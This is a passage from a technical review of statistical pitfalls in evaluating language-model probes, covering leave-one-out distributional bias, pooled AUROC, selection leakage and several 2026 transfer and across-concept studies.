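Each error is K/(K−1) times the concept's distance from the overall mean. R² is one minus the sum of squared errors divided by the sum of squared distances from the overall mean, so for this rule it equals

R² = 1 − (K/(K−1))².

Predicting each held-out concept with the mean of the others gives a leave-one-out R² of −0.27 for nine concepts and −0.19 for twelve. Zero is the wrong baseline for this score because the denominator uses the overall mean, which includes the held-out concept and is therefore unavailable to any predictor fitted without it.

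The baseline falls further when the rule has something to fit. Suppose a researcher fits a straight line by least squares to predict the outcome from a variable that has nothing to do with it. If the variables and outcomes are normally distributed, the expected leave-one-out R² with p useless variables is

1 − (K/(K−1))² × (K−3)/(K−3−p).

| Rule | K = 9 | K = 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of the other concepts | −0.27 | −0.19 |
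| One useless variable | −0.52 | −0.34 |
| Two useless variables | −0.90 | −0.53 |

With nine concepts, a rule with an R² of 0 has a squared error 21% lower than that of the mean rule, though a researcher might take that score to mean that the variable has no predictive value. With twelve concepts, the squared error is 16% lower. Dividing by the mean rule's squared errors, instead of the squared distances from ȳ, gives the mean rule an R² of exactly zero and avoids this misreading. It does not make the result significant, since single values of R² vary a great deal with so few concepts.

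The correlation is the more misleading of the two measures. A heavily penalised regression stays close to the mean of its training data, so its held-out predictions can correlate at −0.9 with the outcomes even if its inputs are pure noise. Someone who expects a useless regression to give a correlation near 0 may mistake this for a strong inverse relationship, and even flip the sign and report it as a success.

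### The same bias with yes-or-no outcomes

Austin, Pe’er and Korem (2025) studied this effect in classification and named it "distributional bias" in *Distributional bias compromises leave-one-out cross-validation*. Suppose that five of nine concepts can be steered and four cannot. The eight training concepts then include four steerable ones (50%) when the held-out concept is steerable and five (62.5%) when it is not, so the held-out label can be inferred from the training set's share of steerable concepts.

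To show how much the average training label reveals about the held-out label, Austin and colleagues built a dummy classifier that ignores its inputs and outputs the negative of that average. With one sample held out at a time, it had an AUROC of 1 on random data. Holding out several samples at a time weakened the effect, but in datasets of 250 to 300 samples, the dummy's average AUROC was still 0.55 with 100 held out. The effect was stronger when one class was rare. With four samples held out, the dummy scored 0.88 when 10% of the labels were positive and 0.76 when half were.

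Ordinary classifiers tend to make the opposite error to that dummy. When their inputs are weak, they predict something close to the average of their training labels. That average is slightly higher when the held-out label is negative than when it is positive. On random data, where a fair test gives 0.5, logistic regression had an average leave-one-out AUROC of 0.23. Random forests and a nearest-neighbour classifier scored 0.48, because their predictions depended less on the overall average. The strength of the regularisation, the penalty that keeps a model's weights small, mattered most. Logistic regression scored 0.48 with the weakest penalty and 0 with the strong ones.

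The bias was smaller on real data. Austin and colleagues cut 49 public classification datasets down to 50 samples each and compared ordinary leave-one-out with a corrected version. The correction raised the median AUROC from 0.74 to 0.81. Datasets with a strong signal hardly changed, while several with a weak signal went from an AUROC of 0 to at least 0.4. In four reanalyses of published medical models, the gains were between 0.005 and 0.021. The bias is therefore minor for a model that predicts well, but severe for a heavily penalised model with little signal. An across-concept study with an unproven predictor may well face the severe bias.

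The correction is called rebalanced leave-one-out. Each time it holds out a sample, it also drops one random training sample with the opposite label. In the example with five steerable concepts, every training set would then have seven concepts, four of them steerable, so the average training label would no longer depend on the label of the held-out concept. On random data, the corrected AUROC of logistic regression was 0.5, as it should be.

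Dropping one more sample has little effect in a dataset of 50 or 250, but with nine concepts it reduces the training set from eight to seven, and the result depends on which concept the procedure drops. One alternative Austin and colleagues list is to fit a separate model for every concept that could be dropped, which takes little compute at this size. They advise against the seemingly simpler fix of subtracting the training average from the predictions, because it made some nearest-neighbour models look better than they were.

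For numerical outcomes, the correction is only partial. It drops the training point that brings the training mean closest to the overall mean without passing it, but sometimes no point brings it close enough. In the nine-score example, holding out 0.93 leaves a training mean of 0.776, and also dropping 0.66 raises it to 0.793, almost exactly the overall mean. Holding out 0.52 leaves a training mean of 0.828, and the best choice, dropping 0.93, lowers it only to 0.813, so the prediction for the worst concept would still be too high. In Austin and colleagues' simulations with random data, the correction moved the median R² from −0.016 to −0.009 instead of to zero. On 19 real regression datasets, it left the median R² unchanged to two decimal places.

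Distributional bias can also affect which model a researcher chooses. It penalises strongly regularised models most, so tuning by leave-one-out tends to favour weak regularisation. In one published case, on complications of immune therapy, leave-one-out selected a less regularised model than the corrected version did. Nested cross-validation, which repeats the tuning inside each fold, did not remove the bias when the outer loop was ordinary leave-one-out.

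An older result from language models may be a case of this. *FewNLU* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) compared ways of choosing training settings for the language model DeBERTa with only 64 labelled examples, and checked whether settings that did well in validation also did well on a large test set. Under leave-one-out, the rank correlation between validation and test performance was −0.80 on yes-or-no questions, −0.51 on judging whether one sentence implies another, and 0.20 on word meanings. With repeated random splits into halves, the correlations were 0.71, 0.83 and 0.95. On the sentence-implication task, the settings chosen by leave-one-out reached 64% accuracy, against 79% for those chosen by random splits.

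Zheng and colleagues blamed validating on a single example at a time, which makes selection close to random. Near-random selection would explain correlations near zero better than strongly negative ones. Distributional bias could produce negative correlations, but they did not test for it, and three tasks are too few to determine the cause.

### Pooling scores and averaging AUROCs

Transfer tests largely avoid distributional bias. Each fold contains both positives and negatives, and if every concept has the same share of positives, holding one out doesn't change the share in the training set. Even if the shares differ, shifting all of the probe's scores by the same amount doesn't change the AUROC within a fold. But this protection applies only if the researcher computes one AUROC per concept and averages them.

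The alternative is to pool the held-out scores from all the folds and compute a single AUROC. With nine concepts of equal size, eight out of nine positive–negative pairs come from different concepts, and so from different probes. The pooled AUROC therefore depends on whether the probes' scores are on the same scale.

Differences in scale between concepts can lower the pooled AUROC a great deal. Suppose the scores of positives and of negatives within each concept are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and the AUROC within every concept is 0.79. If the scores shift up or down from one concept to the next with a standard deviation of 2, the pooled AUROC of nine concepts will be around 0.66.

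Pooling can also produce a high AUROC when the probe can't separate positives from negatives within any concept. Suppose two concepts have 100 examples each. In the first, 90 examples are positive and the probe happens to give every example a high score. In the second, 10 are positive and all the scores are low. The probe has learned only which concept a text belongs to, so its scores are random within each concept and both AUROCs are 0.5. When the examples are pooled, 8,100 of the 10,000 positive-negative pairs compare a high-scoring positive from the first concept with a low-scoring negative from the second, and the AUROC is 0.90.

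The per-concept average is the right summary of how well a probe ranks texts within a new concept. Pooling is closer to applying one cut-off to texts about many concepts at once, but it still mixes the outputs of K probes, while the final system will use only one.

In across-concept prediction, a single held-out concept has no AUROC, so scores must be pooled across folds, which introduces distributional bias. Leave-pair-out cross-validation is one way to avoid this bias. It holds out two concepts at a time, one positive and one negative, and tests whether the rule gives the positive one a higher score. Both scores come from the same fitted rule, and every training set has the same mix of labels. With five steerable concepts and four others, there are 20 such pairs. O'Connell and Speiser found that leave-pair-out has the smallest variance among comparable schemes for AUROC, for the same reason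 that leave-one-out does for ordinary averages. The 20 comparisons still involve only nine concepts, so they are far from independent.

### Choosing layers, features and cut-offs

Leave-one-out prevents leakage only in steps that the researcher repeats in each fold. If the researcher makes a choice once, using all the concepts, information about each held-out concept leaks into the prediction for that concept, which almost always makes the result look better.

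The most common example is reporting the layer with the highest held-out mean. Suppose ten layers are equally good and chance moves each layer's mean independently with a standard deviation of 0.02. The highest of the ten means will then be about 0.03 too high on average. Neighbouring layers usually give similar scores, which reduces the effect. A hard concept also tends to be hard at every layer, which reduces the effect because noise shared by all layers cannot favour one of them.

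Setting a cut-off with the held-out concept's labels leaks information in the same way. With hundreds of examples per concept, fitting noise raises accuracy only slightly. The larger problem is that the accuracy then describes a system that gets labelled examples of every new concept before use, whereas the held-out test was meant to measure performance without them.

Choosing among predictors does the most damage in across-concept work, because there are few data points and many things to measure about a concept. If a researcher tries 20 independent predictors that are all useless, the chance that at least one of them passes a test at the 5% level is

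1 − 0.95^20 = 64%.

With nine concepts, the best of 20 useless predictors has an absolute correlation of at least 0.70 with the outcome about half the time. With twelve concepts, the figure is 0.61. Running leave-one-out afterwards on only the best predictor does not reveal that it is useless, because the held-out concepts have already helped to choose it. A predictor with a correlation of 0.70 over nine concepts will have a leave-one-out R² of about 0.16 if no single concept has an outsized influence on the fitted line, whereas the expected value for one useless predictor chosen in advance is −0.52.

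Vabalas, Gowen and colleagues (2019), in *Machine learning algorithm validation with a limited sample size*, measured which kinds of leakage matter most. They generated random data with 50 features and two equal classes, so that the correct accuracy was 50%, and varied the number of samples from 20 to 1,000. Their classifiers first selected the most promising features and then tuned their parameters. They compared five ways of validating the result, with 50 runs at each sample size:

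- When they selected features and tuned parameters on all the data, and cross-validated only the final fit, accuracy was well above 50%. The excess was largest in small samples but still visible at 1,000.
- When only the feature selection used all the data, accuracy was significantly above 50% at every sample size.
- When only the tuning used all the data, the bias was much smaller. It was significant at 56% of the sample sizes for a flexible classifier, a support vector machine, and at 2% for logistic regression.
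- When they kept both steps inside the training data, by nested cross-validation or a single split into training and test sets, accuracy stayed at about 50% at all but a few sample sizes.

Feature selection probably caused the most bias because these models relied on it heavily, and Vabalas and colleagues warn that tuning could matter more elsewhere. The bias also grew with the number of features per sample, so it could be large when someone selects the best few of a model's 4,096 activations using all the concepts and then cross-validates a probe on them.

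A smaller demonstration used ten random points with two features each. A classifier trained on all ten was 81% accurate on two of them, averaged over 1,000 repetitions. A classifier trained only on the other eight was 50% accurate on those two. Frank found the same gap between training and held-out accuracy with shuffled labels and thousands of features.

Varoquaux's second experiment is closer to a benchmark with few concepts, because its data came in a small number of groups. It used brain scans of one person looking at faces and places over 12 sessions, with the labels swapped in every other session so that no method could beat 50% except by chance. Varoquaux then ran almost 50 standard analysis pipelines, which differed in the classifier, the number of features and the amount of smoothing. With all 12 sessions, their accuracies ranged from 44% to 52%. The best pipeline reached 57% with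 six sessions and 71% with four. A researcher who had tried several pipelines and reported the best would have had a publishable result from data without any signal. Twelve groups gave fairly good protection against this, but each session supplied many scans with both labels, so the experiment resembles a transfer test more than a study with one data point per concept.

Reported accuracy tends to fall as sample size grows, which is the pattern that selection would produce. Vabalas and colleagues collected 55 studies that used machine learning to tell autistic from non-autistic people, with a median of 80 participants. The correlation between reported accuracy and the logarithm of the sample size was −0.70, although more training data should, if anything, improve real accuracy. Varoquaux found a similar decline across several reviews of brain imaging studies, but pointed out that it could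 also arise because large studies tend to include more varied patients, who are harder to classify. Leakage and selective reporting are enough to produce such a decline in the simulations, but the surveys cannot show how much of the published decline they caused.

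## Transfer tests: studies that hold out a whole concept, topic or dataset

*The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (Azaria and Mitchell, 2023) reports an early transfer test using true and false statements about six topics, such as cities, animals and chemical elements. Azaria and Mitchell trained a small neural network to tell true from false using a language model's activations, holding out one topic at a time for testing. Average accuracy was between 71% and 83%, depending on the language model, compared with 50% for guessing. The test makes sense because the label means the same thing in every topic. But six topics are very few, and by the rank argument a seventh would have a one in seven chance of scoring below all of them.

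Studies from 2026 hold out concepts, topics, text collections or robot tasks, and each study has nine to 17 of these groups. Scores usually fall when a whole group is held out, but the size of the drop varies widely.

### Thirteen safety concepts

Lee and Kondor removed each of 13 concepts in turn from a set of probes. They wanted to move probes from one language model to another without labelling new data, so their procedure differs from an ordinary transfer test:

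1. Train one probe per concept on the source model, Qwen-2.5-7B.
2. Set one concept aside and take the space spanned by the directions of the other 12 probes.
3. Run the same unlabelled texts through the source model and a target model, and fit a linear map from the target's activations to positions in that 12-dimensional space.
4. Apply the removed concept's own probe to the target model, using only the part of its direction that lies in the space, and compute the AUROC.

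The first step uses the removed concept's labels, so the test shows whether a space built for 12 concepts happens to preserve the information needed to detect a thirteenth, not whether a probe trained on those 12 can detect it.

The in-span fraction measures how much of the removed probe's direction lies in the space spanned by the 12 other directions. It equals |w′|²/|w|², where w is the removed probe's direction and w′ is its projection onto that space. It is 1 if w lies entirely within the space and 0 if w is at right angles to all 12 directions. Activations in Qwen-2.5-7B have 3,584 dimensions, so a random direction would have an in-span fraction of about 12/3,584, or 0.003.

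| Removed concept | In-span fraction | AUROC, Qwen-2.5-3B | AUROC, Qwen-2.5-14B | AUROC, Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 0.003 | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Moderation | 0.021 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.76 |
| Financial crime | 0.158 | 0.65 | 0.63 | 0.59 |
| Jailbreaking | 0.161 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Toxicity | 0.173 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.65 |
| Drug abuse | 0.176 | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.59 |
| Privacy violation | 0.206 | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.47 |
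| Non-violent unethical behaviour | 0.217 | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Harmful content in general | 0.219 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| Violence | 0.226 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Hate speech | 0.234 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.69 |
| Sexual content | 0.254 | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Discrimination | 0.288 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.72 |

Sentiment is the clearest failure. The other 12 concepts all concern harmful or forbidden content, and they cover sentiment no better than they would cover a random direction. But the target models do represent sentiment. In a similar test with 11 concepts, Lee and Kondor also fitted a map between the models' full activations, without restricting it to the shared space. The AUROC for sentiment in Mistral-7B was 0.97 with the full map and 0.49 with the restricted one.

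Lee and Kondor describe moderation as a similar failure, but its AUROC of about 0.75 is above the average for the 13 concepts, even though only 2% of its direction lies in the space. The other concepts near chance are privacy violation and sexual content, whose in-span fractions are about ten and twelve times as high as moderation's. (The score for sexual content has a 95% margin of 0.12, so it may not be quite as bad as it looks.)

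Across the 13 concepts, the correlation between the in-span fraction and the AUROC in Qwen-2.5-3B is 0.01. The 95% interval runs from about −0.54 to 0.56, so a moderate relationship in either direction is still possible. The relationship was clear in artificial data, where accuracy fell smoothly from 99% to 51% as Lee and Kondor gradually rotated a concept out of the shared space. It is less clear for real concepts because two probes can point in different directions and still respond to the same texts. Lee and Kondor give this explanation for jailbreaking, which has an AUROC of 0.93 with only 16% of its direction in the shared space.

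They also report correlations of 0.74 to 0.80 between the in-span fraction and the AUROC across 18 concepts. However, 11 of those concepts had helped to define the space, so their fractions were close to 1. Those 11 had a mean AUROC of 0.89, while the other seven had means of 0.71 to 0.74, depending on the target model. A difference like this between two groups produces a high correlation even if the fraction is useless for ranking concepts that did not help to define the space, which is what someone with a new concept would want it for.

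The mean AUROC in Qwen-2.5-3B is 0.69 and the standard deviation is 0.13, the same as in the invented nine-score example. Judging by the reported margins, sampling error accounts for only about 5% of the variance. The t interval for the mean runs from 0.61 to 0.77.

A smaller benchmark with nine of the 13 concepts would have a mean score between 0.63 and 0.76, depending on which of the 715 possible sets it used. About 71% of these sets leave out at least one of the three concepts near chance (sentiment, privacy violation and sexual content). Adding target models does little to reduce this dependence on the choice of concepts, because mostly the same concepts are hard across the three models, with toxicity the main exception.

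The scores also depend on which other concepts are in the set. In a test with eight other concepts, privacy violation had an AUROC of 0.68 and sexual content had 0.76, far above their scores in the table. Eight of the 13 concepts are harm categories from a single dataset, BeaverTails, so the 13 are not independent samples. Removing violence, for example, still leaves seven closely related categories. Sentiment has no closely related concepts in the set, so its score is perhaps the best guide to how an unrelated concept would do.

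### Fourteen topics

Some probes lose very little when a topic is held out. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) repeatedly gave a language model two tasks and let it choose which one to do. They used the choices to calculate a preference score for each task, then trained a linear probe to predict the scores from the model's activations. The tasks covered 14 topics, including mathematics, coding and fiction.

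The correlation between predicted and actual preferences on ordinary held-out tasks was 0.867 in Gemma-3-27B and 0.943 in Qwen-3.5-122B. When each topic was held out in turn, the correlations fell to 0.834 and 0.872. The variance explained fell from 75% to 70% in Gemma and from 89% to 76% in Qwen.

These correlations pool the predictions from all 14 folds, so they are hard to interpret for any one topic. Suppose differences between topics account for half the variance in preferences, and a probe predicts each topic's average perfectly but cannot predict which tasks the model prefers within a topic. Its pooled correlation would be 0.71. Under this assumption, a probe with a pooled correlation of 0.83 must predict some of the variation within topics, but it could still be weak within several of them. Distributional bias, by contrast, may lower the pooled correlation a little.

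The error bars have the problem described earlier because Gilg and colleagues calculated them from the number of tasks. With 4,000 tasks, the interval for Gemma is narrow, about 0.82 to 0.84. An interval for new topics would require the 14 separate correlations.

A probe that transfers well across topics may also transfer poorly across other kinds of group. The same probe predicted the preferences of Gemma playing an "evil" character with a correlation of only 0.24, so testing only on new topics would have greatly overestimated how well it would work on a new character. It still did better than simply predicting the model's normal preferences, which had a correlation of −0.15 with the evil character's.

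Gilg and colleagues also checked how much the probe depends on each of its five source datasets. They removed one dataset at a time, refitted the preference scores and the probe, and compared the new direction with the original. The cosine between the two (1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones) was 0.96 without BailBench, a dataset of tasks that models may want to refuse. It was only 0.71, an angle of about 45 degrees, without Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions.

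Part of this change could come from having less data, since removing Alpaca removed a quarter of the training tasks. But removing WildChat, a collection of real user requests, removed just as many and gave a cosine of 0.83, so the content of a group matters as well as its size. In leave-one-concept-out, removing one unusual concept could have a similar effect on the direction. Predictions may stay the same even when the direction changes, because activations vary very little along many directions.

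### Nine collections of learners' writing

*Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora* reports a less encouraging result for probes that estimate language proficiency, using 6,049 texts from nine corpora in seven languages. The score is a weighted kappa, which penalises large errors more than small ones and is 1 for perfect agreement with the assigned levels and 0 for chance agreement. Averaged over seven embedding models and five kinds of probe, kappa fell 35%, from 0.587 with a random split to 0.379 with a whole corpus held out.

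A baseline that used only text, sentence and word length fell from 0.446 under a random split to 0.336 on a new corpus. The probes' advantage over it shrank from 0.141 to 0.043, so most of what they appeared to add under the random split did not carry over.

The held-out test used 2,295 fitted probes, all tested on the same nine corpora. If kappa varied between corpora with a standard deviation of 0.13, as AUROC did across Lee and Kondor's concepts, the 95% margin for the mean would be about 0.10. The overall fall of 0.21 would be well outside that margin, but the remaining advantage of 0.043 over the baseline would be hard to distinguish from chance unless the probes and the baseline tend to do well and badly on the same corpora.

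The nine corpora may also not all be independent. Three of them (Czech, German and Italian) come from one project, MERLIN, so holding out one leaves the other two in training. Two others are in Portuguese. The corpora also differ in how widely their proficiency levels are spread. Only two of the 806 Italian texts are above the lower-intermediate level, and kappa tends to be low when nearly all texts belong to a few neighbouring levels. A low score on such a corpus may therefore reflect how the labels are distributed more than how well the probe works.

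In the final layer of one model, Qwen3-4B, the two lowest held-out scores were for Estonian and Arabic, the only non-Indo-European languages tested. If the nine corpora were ranked at random, any two chosen in advance would have a 1 in 36 chance of taking the bottom two places. But this pattern came from inspecting the results of one model at one layer, so it is better treated as a hypothesis to test with more languages.

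Holding out corpora also changed which kind of probe looked best. With each probe at its best layer, the neural network classifier was the best of the five kinds for six of the seven embedding models under a random split, but for only one when corpora were held out. Each of the other four kinds was best for at least one of the remaining six models.

Choosing the best layer by its held-out score also had a larger effect than choosing it under a random split. For Qwen3-4B, the five probes averaged 0.452 at their best layers and 0.372 over all layers, a difference of 0.08, compared with 0.04 under a random split. When scores fluctuate more between layers, the highest score is more likely to be high by chance, so the best-layer scores are probably more inflated in the held-out test, where accuracy matters most.

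### A word-count baseline below chance

Mathematics offers unusually clear labels for a transfer test. *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure of mathematics* (Gangloff, 2026) tested whether language models represent facts such as "the integers are an abelian group". It combined 18 mathematical objects and 17 structures from algebra, graph theory and topology into 2,604 statements of the form "x is a c" or "x is not a c". A linear probe predicted from the activations whether each statement was true. For each structure, the probe was trained only on statements about the other structures.

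The hardest cases are near misses, where the object belongs to a broader structure but not to the one named. For example, the symmetric group S₃ is a group but not an abelian group. The AUROC for separating near misses from true statements was about 0.85 in a 7-billion-parameter model and 0.98 in a 32-billion-parameter model. The AUROC was the same when Gangloff held out one object at a time instead of one structure, so the probe seems to detect something that many structures have in common.

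A probe trained on word counts had an AUROC of 0.58 with one object held out and 0.20 with one structure held out. The second figure is well below the chance level of 0.5, and it would become 0.80 if every score were multiplied by −1. The word counts therefore contain information about the answer, but the pattern that the probe learned from the other structures is reversed in the held-out one.

Chance is one of several ways this could happen. It could easily explain a score like Lee and Kondor's 0.46 for privacy violation, which has a margin of 0.08. It is much less likely to explain 0.20, although the 264 near-miss statements are variations on at most 44 pairs of an object and a structure.

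Another is distributional bias. If two objects each belong to four of eight structures, and the held-out structure includes only the first object, then in the training data the first belongs to three of seven structures (43%) and the second to four of seven (57%). A probe that learns how often each object belongs to a structure will score the second higher on the held-out structure, even though only the first belongs to it. However, Gangloff's statements come in affirmative and negated versions, so each object appears about equally often in true and false statements. This should cancel much of the effect for a probe that only counts single words.

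The remaining possibility is a real pattern that reverses, such as a word or phrasing that tends to appear in true statements about most structures but in false ones about the held-out structure.

The score of 0.20 alone can't separate these explanations, but shuffling the labels would help. A researcher could randomly reassign which objects belong to which structures, keep all the statements about each pair consistent with the new assignment, and repeat the whole test many times. If the average AUROC stayed well below 0.5, the design of the test would explain the low score, because shuffling would have removed any real pattern. If the average returned to 0.5, a reversed pattern would be more likely.

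For the larger model, the gap between the two probes grows from 0.40 with held-out objects to 0.78 with held-out structures, but only because the baseline's score falls. The activation probe does not improve. Until the cause of the low baseline is known, it shouldn't count as extra evidence for the activation probe. It makes more sense to compare the activation probe with 0.5, or with the word-count score of 0.58.

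Gangloff also used a set of minimal contrasts, each with one structure and two objects, only one of which belongs to the structure. For the larger model, the probe was right in all 72 comparisons, but these come from only six contrasts. If we treat the six as a random sample and count each as one success, the lower 95% bound on the share of contrasts the probe gets right is 61%.

### How many training tasks a probe needs

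All the tests so far train on every group except one. Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations*, also trained on fewer groups, which shows how transfer changes with their number. They studied π0.5, a model that controls a robot arm from camera images and written instructions. Their linear probe estimates how much of a task remains, from 1 at the start to 0 at the end. The benchmark has ten simulated tasks, such as putting a flower in a vase or taking a book from a shelf, with 500 recorded runs of each.

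They trained a probe on each of the 1,022 possible selections of one to nine tasks and tested it on the tasks it had not seen. With one training task, the mean R² was about 0.05, barely better than a constant guess. It rose to about 0.37 with three training tasks and then levelled off. A probe tested on new runs of tasks it had trained on had an R² of 0.95.

The plateau suggests that leave-one-concept-out reduces performance very little on average by training on eight groups instead of nine. It also suggests that adding a few more training groups of the same kind would not close the gap to 0.95. Both conclusions are based on one robot model and one feature, and the curve might look quite different for concepts in text.

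The R² of the best selection rose much further, from 0.39 with one training task to 0.71 with two and about 0.85 with eight. Bhardwaj and colleagues take this as a sign that more tasks improve transfer, but much of the rise could come from the test design. A probe trained on one task is tested on the other nine, whereas a probe trained on eight is tested on only two, so the best selection of eight may be the one that leaves the two easiest tasks for testing.

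In the invented nine-score example, the mean of all nine AUROCs is 0.79, but the mean of the best two is 0.915 and the best single score is 0.93, without any change in the probe. The mean over all selections avoids this inflation because every task appears equally often in the test sets at each size.

The same mechanism helps explain why the results became more variable as the number of training tasks grew. With nine training tasks, there are only ten selections, each tested on a single task, so nothing averages out the differences between tasks. Some selections had a negative R² at every size, meaning they did worse than always guessing the test tasks' average. Unlike AUROC, R² also penalises a probe that tracks progress perfectly but is always too high by the same amount.

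### The spread depends on the method

Bhardwaj and colleagues report separate scores for held-out tasks in another experiment. They corrupted the robot's camera images partway through a run and compared several detectors meant to notice when something has gone wrong. They trained the detectors on three of six tasks and tested them on the other three, covering all 20 possible splits.

One detector measures how far the activations are from those in normal runs. Its AUROC for judging single moments of a run fell from 0.99 on familiar tasks to 0.86 on new ones, and its averages for the six held-out tasks ranged from 0.76 to 0.93. A second detector is a small neural network trained on labelled failures. It scored about the same on new tasks as on familiar ones, and its averages for the six held-out tasks were all between 0.94 and 0.98.

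The standard deviation across held-out tasks was 0.064 for the distance-based detector and 0.013 for the neural network. These spreads would give 95% margins for the mean of about 0.05 and 0.01 with nine tasks, and about 0.04 and 0.01 with twelve. Nine tasks would therefore be more than enough to estimate the neural network's mean score to within a few hundredths, but not enough for the distance-based detector.

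A standard deviation estimated from six tasks is very uncertain. If the scores are roughly normal, the true spread could be from 0.04 to 0.16 for the distance-based detector and from 0.008 to 0.033 for the neural network. These ranges don't overlap, even though both detectors were tested on the same tasks and corrupted images. A researcher planning a benchmark therefore can't take the between-concept spread from a study of a different kind of probe, even if the concepts are the same.

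## Across-concept prediction: studies in which each concept is one data point

In across-concept prediction, each concept has a single outcome value, such as how strongly it responds to steering or which layer of a model represents it most clearly. A study of nine concepts therefore has only nine data points.

Six studies from 2026 make claims about prediction across concepts or bear closely on such claims, but only two hold out any concepts. Some of the others report p values as small as 10⁻¹⁸ or 10⁻³⁶ because they count each concept once for every language model they measured it in.

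### The order in which seven concepts appear

In *The Concept Allocation Zone*, Henry (2026) measured how deep in a model each concept becomes separable. At every layer, Henry divided the distance between the average activations of texts with and without the concept by the spread within the two groups. A concept's position is the layer where this ratio peaks, as a share of the model's depth. Henry predicted that concepts would appear in much the same order in different models, and tested this on seven concepts: credibility, certainty, causation, temporal order, sentiment, negation and moral valence.

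The measure of agreement was Kendall's tau, which is the share of concept pairs that two orderings rank in the same order minus the share they rank in the opposite order. Seven concepts form 21 pairs. Henry compared each model's ordering with the consensus of all the models. Henry published a strong result in May 2026 and withdrew it in August after recomputing it.

| Analysis | Concepts | Models | Median tau | Models with positive tau | p |
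|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First version | 7 | 26 | 0.473 | 26 | 1.49×10⁻⁸ |
| Recomputed, highest-scoring peak | 7 | 29 | 0.05 | 17 | 0.54 |
| Recomputed, tallest peak | 7 | 29 | 0.43 | not given | not given |
| Companion study, tallest peak | 17 | 28 | 0.404 | 27 | 1.49×10⁻⁸ |

The two recomputed results use the same activations but differ because many concepts have more than one peak, and a researcher has to choose which one to count. In GPT-2-XL, for example, credibility peaks at 19% of the model's depth and again at 94%. One convention takes the tallest peak, while the other takes the peak with the best combined score for height above its surroundings, width and the extent to which the activations lie along a single direction.

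With seven concepts, this choice can decide the result. Moving one concept from one end of an ordering to the other reverses six of the 21 pairs and changes tau by 0.57, compared with 0.24 for 17 concepts. Henry treats 0.05 as the main result because the combined score is the framework's own definition. Henry counts the prediction as not supported for seven concepts and partially supported for 17.

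The p value of 1.49×10⁻⁸ appears twice in the table because it is the smallest value the test could give. If each model's tau were equally likely to be positive or negative, all 26 would be positive with probability 1/2²⁶, which is 1.49×10⁻⁸. In the companion study, tau was positive for 27 models and exactly zero for one, and a two-sided test gives 2/2²⁷, the same number. A median tau of 0.15 would have produced the same p value, as long as every model's tau was positive.

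Zero may also be the wrong baseline for tau. If the consensus includes the model being compared with it, the model is partly compared with itself, which raises tau. With 26 models that ordered their concepts independently at random, tau would then average about 0.13. Henry could not reconstruct how the first version handled this.

### Models mistaken for extra concepts

In Henry's test, the models are the sample, so it measures whether another model would put these seven concepts, measured with these texts, in a similar order. A reader may be more interested in whether grammatical concepts generally appear earlier than abstract ones. For that question, the sample is the seven concepts, however many models Henry tests.

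Adding models to the existing 29 doesn't help because every model is measured on the same texts, so they all share each concept's peculiarities. One language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, wrote all the texts for the seven concepts. If its negation texts contained an unusually obvious word, negation would appear early in every model. In a companion study, Henry checked this on four models by swapping in texts from 14 different generators. The broad ordering of categories held, but a concept's position moved by a median of 9.4 percentage points of depth. The 17 concepts lie between 21% and 81% depth, less than four points apart on average, so a shift of that size can move a concept two or three places.

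Extra models therefore run into the same kind of limit as extra examples per concept, and a standard formula for grouped data shows how soon. Suppose a researcher measures K concepts in M models, and the results for the same concept in two models have a correlation of r. The measurements are then worth about

KM / (1 + (M−1)r)

independent data points. Seven concepts in 26 models give 182 measurements. If r is 0.5, these are worth 13.5 data points, and an unlimited number of models would bring the total to only K/r, or 14. If r is 0.9, they are worth fewer than eight. The formula applies to averages over concepts and to correlations with any property that is the same in every model, such as how abstract a concept is.

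In an exploratory analysis of 182 measurements, Henry correlated the loss of separation in a model's last layers with how similar the concept's words are in the model's output vocabulary, and found r = 0.173 with p = 0.019. If each concept's word similarity is much the same in every model, and the loss for a given concept has a correlation of only 0.1 between models, the 182 measurements carry as much information as 52 independent ones, and p rises to about 0.22. Henry warns that the reported p values are too small and relies instead on the size and direction of the effects.

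### A near-perfect ranking of six concepts

Henry also predicted that abstract concepts would take shape over a wider range of layers than concrete ones, and ranked the concepts by abstraction before looking at the widths. The test left out credibility, whose widths varied a great deal, and used the other six concepts in 22 models. The correlation over all 132 measurements was 0.294. Henry correctly treated each concept as one data point when calculating the p value, and shuffling the ranking among the six concepts' average widths gave p = 0.003.

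Six concepts have 720 possible orderings, so the smallest possible p value is 1/720 (0.0014) for a one-sided test and 2/720 (0.0028) for a two-sided one. If the test was two-sided, a p value of 0.003 means the average widths followed the predicted ranking as closely as any ordering could. If it was one-sided, only one ordering would have fitted better. Adding more models could not have made the result much more significant in either case.

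Leaving out a concept weakens the evidence somewhat. Of the 5,040 orderings of seven concepts, 74 are perfectly ascending or descending after the right concept is removed. A researcher free to drop any one concept would find a perfect ranking by chance 1.5% of the time, about five times the p value. Henry gives a reason for dropping credibility, and 1.5% would still be fairly strong evidence. But Henry calls the result exploratory because six concepts are too few for a proper test.

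The companion study repeated the test with 17 concepts in 45 models and found a correlation of 0.307 (p = 3.7×10⁻¹⁸). The p value was calculated as if all 765 measurements were independent. If each concept is one data point, the ranking's correlation with the 17 average widths must be at least 0.48 to be significant. It could be that high even though the pooled correlation is 0.307, because averaging over models removes noise and usually raises the correlation.

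### Predicting which concepts respond to steering

Billa's accessibility score is a better predictor, but how well it predicts depends on which concepts are compared. Billa first tried a mixed set of tasks, such as arithmetic, capital cities and past tenses, which differ in prompt format and number of possible answers. The rank correlation between accessibility and steering effect was 0.18 (p = 0.54). That p value implies about 14 data points, which matches the number of task types in Billa's example prompts. With 14 points, the 95% interval runs from −0.39 to 0.65.

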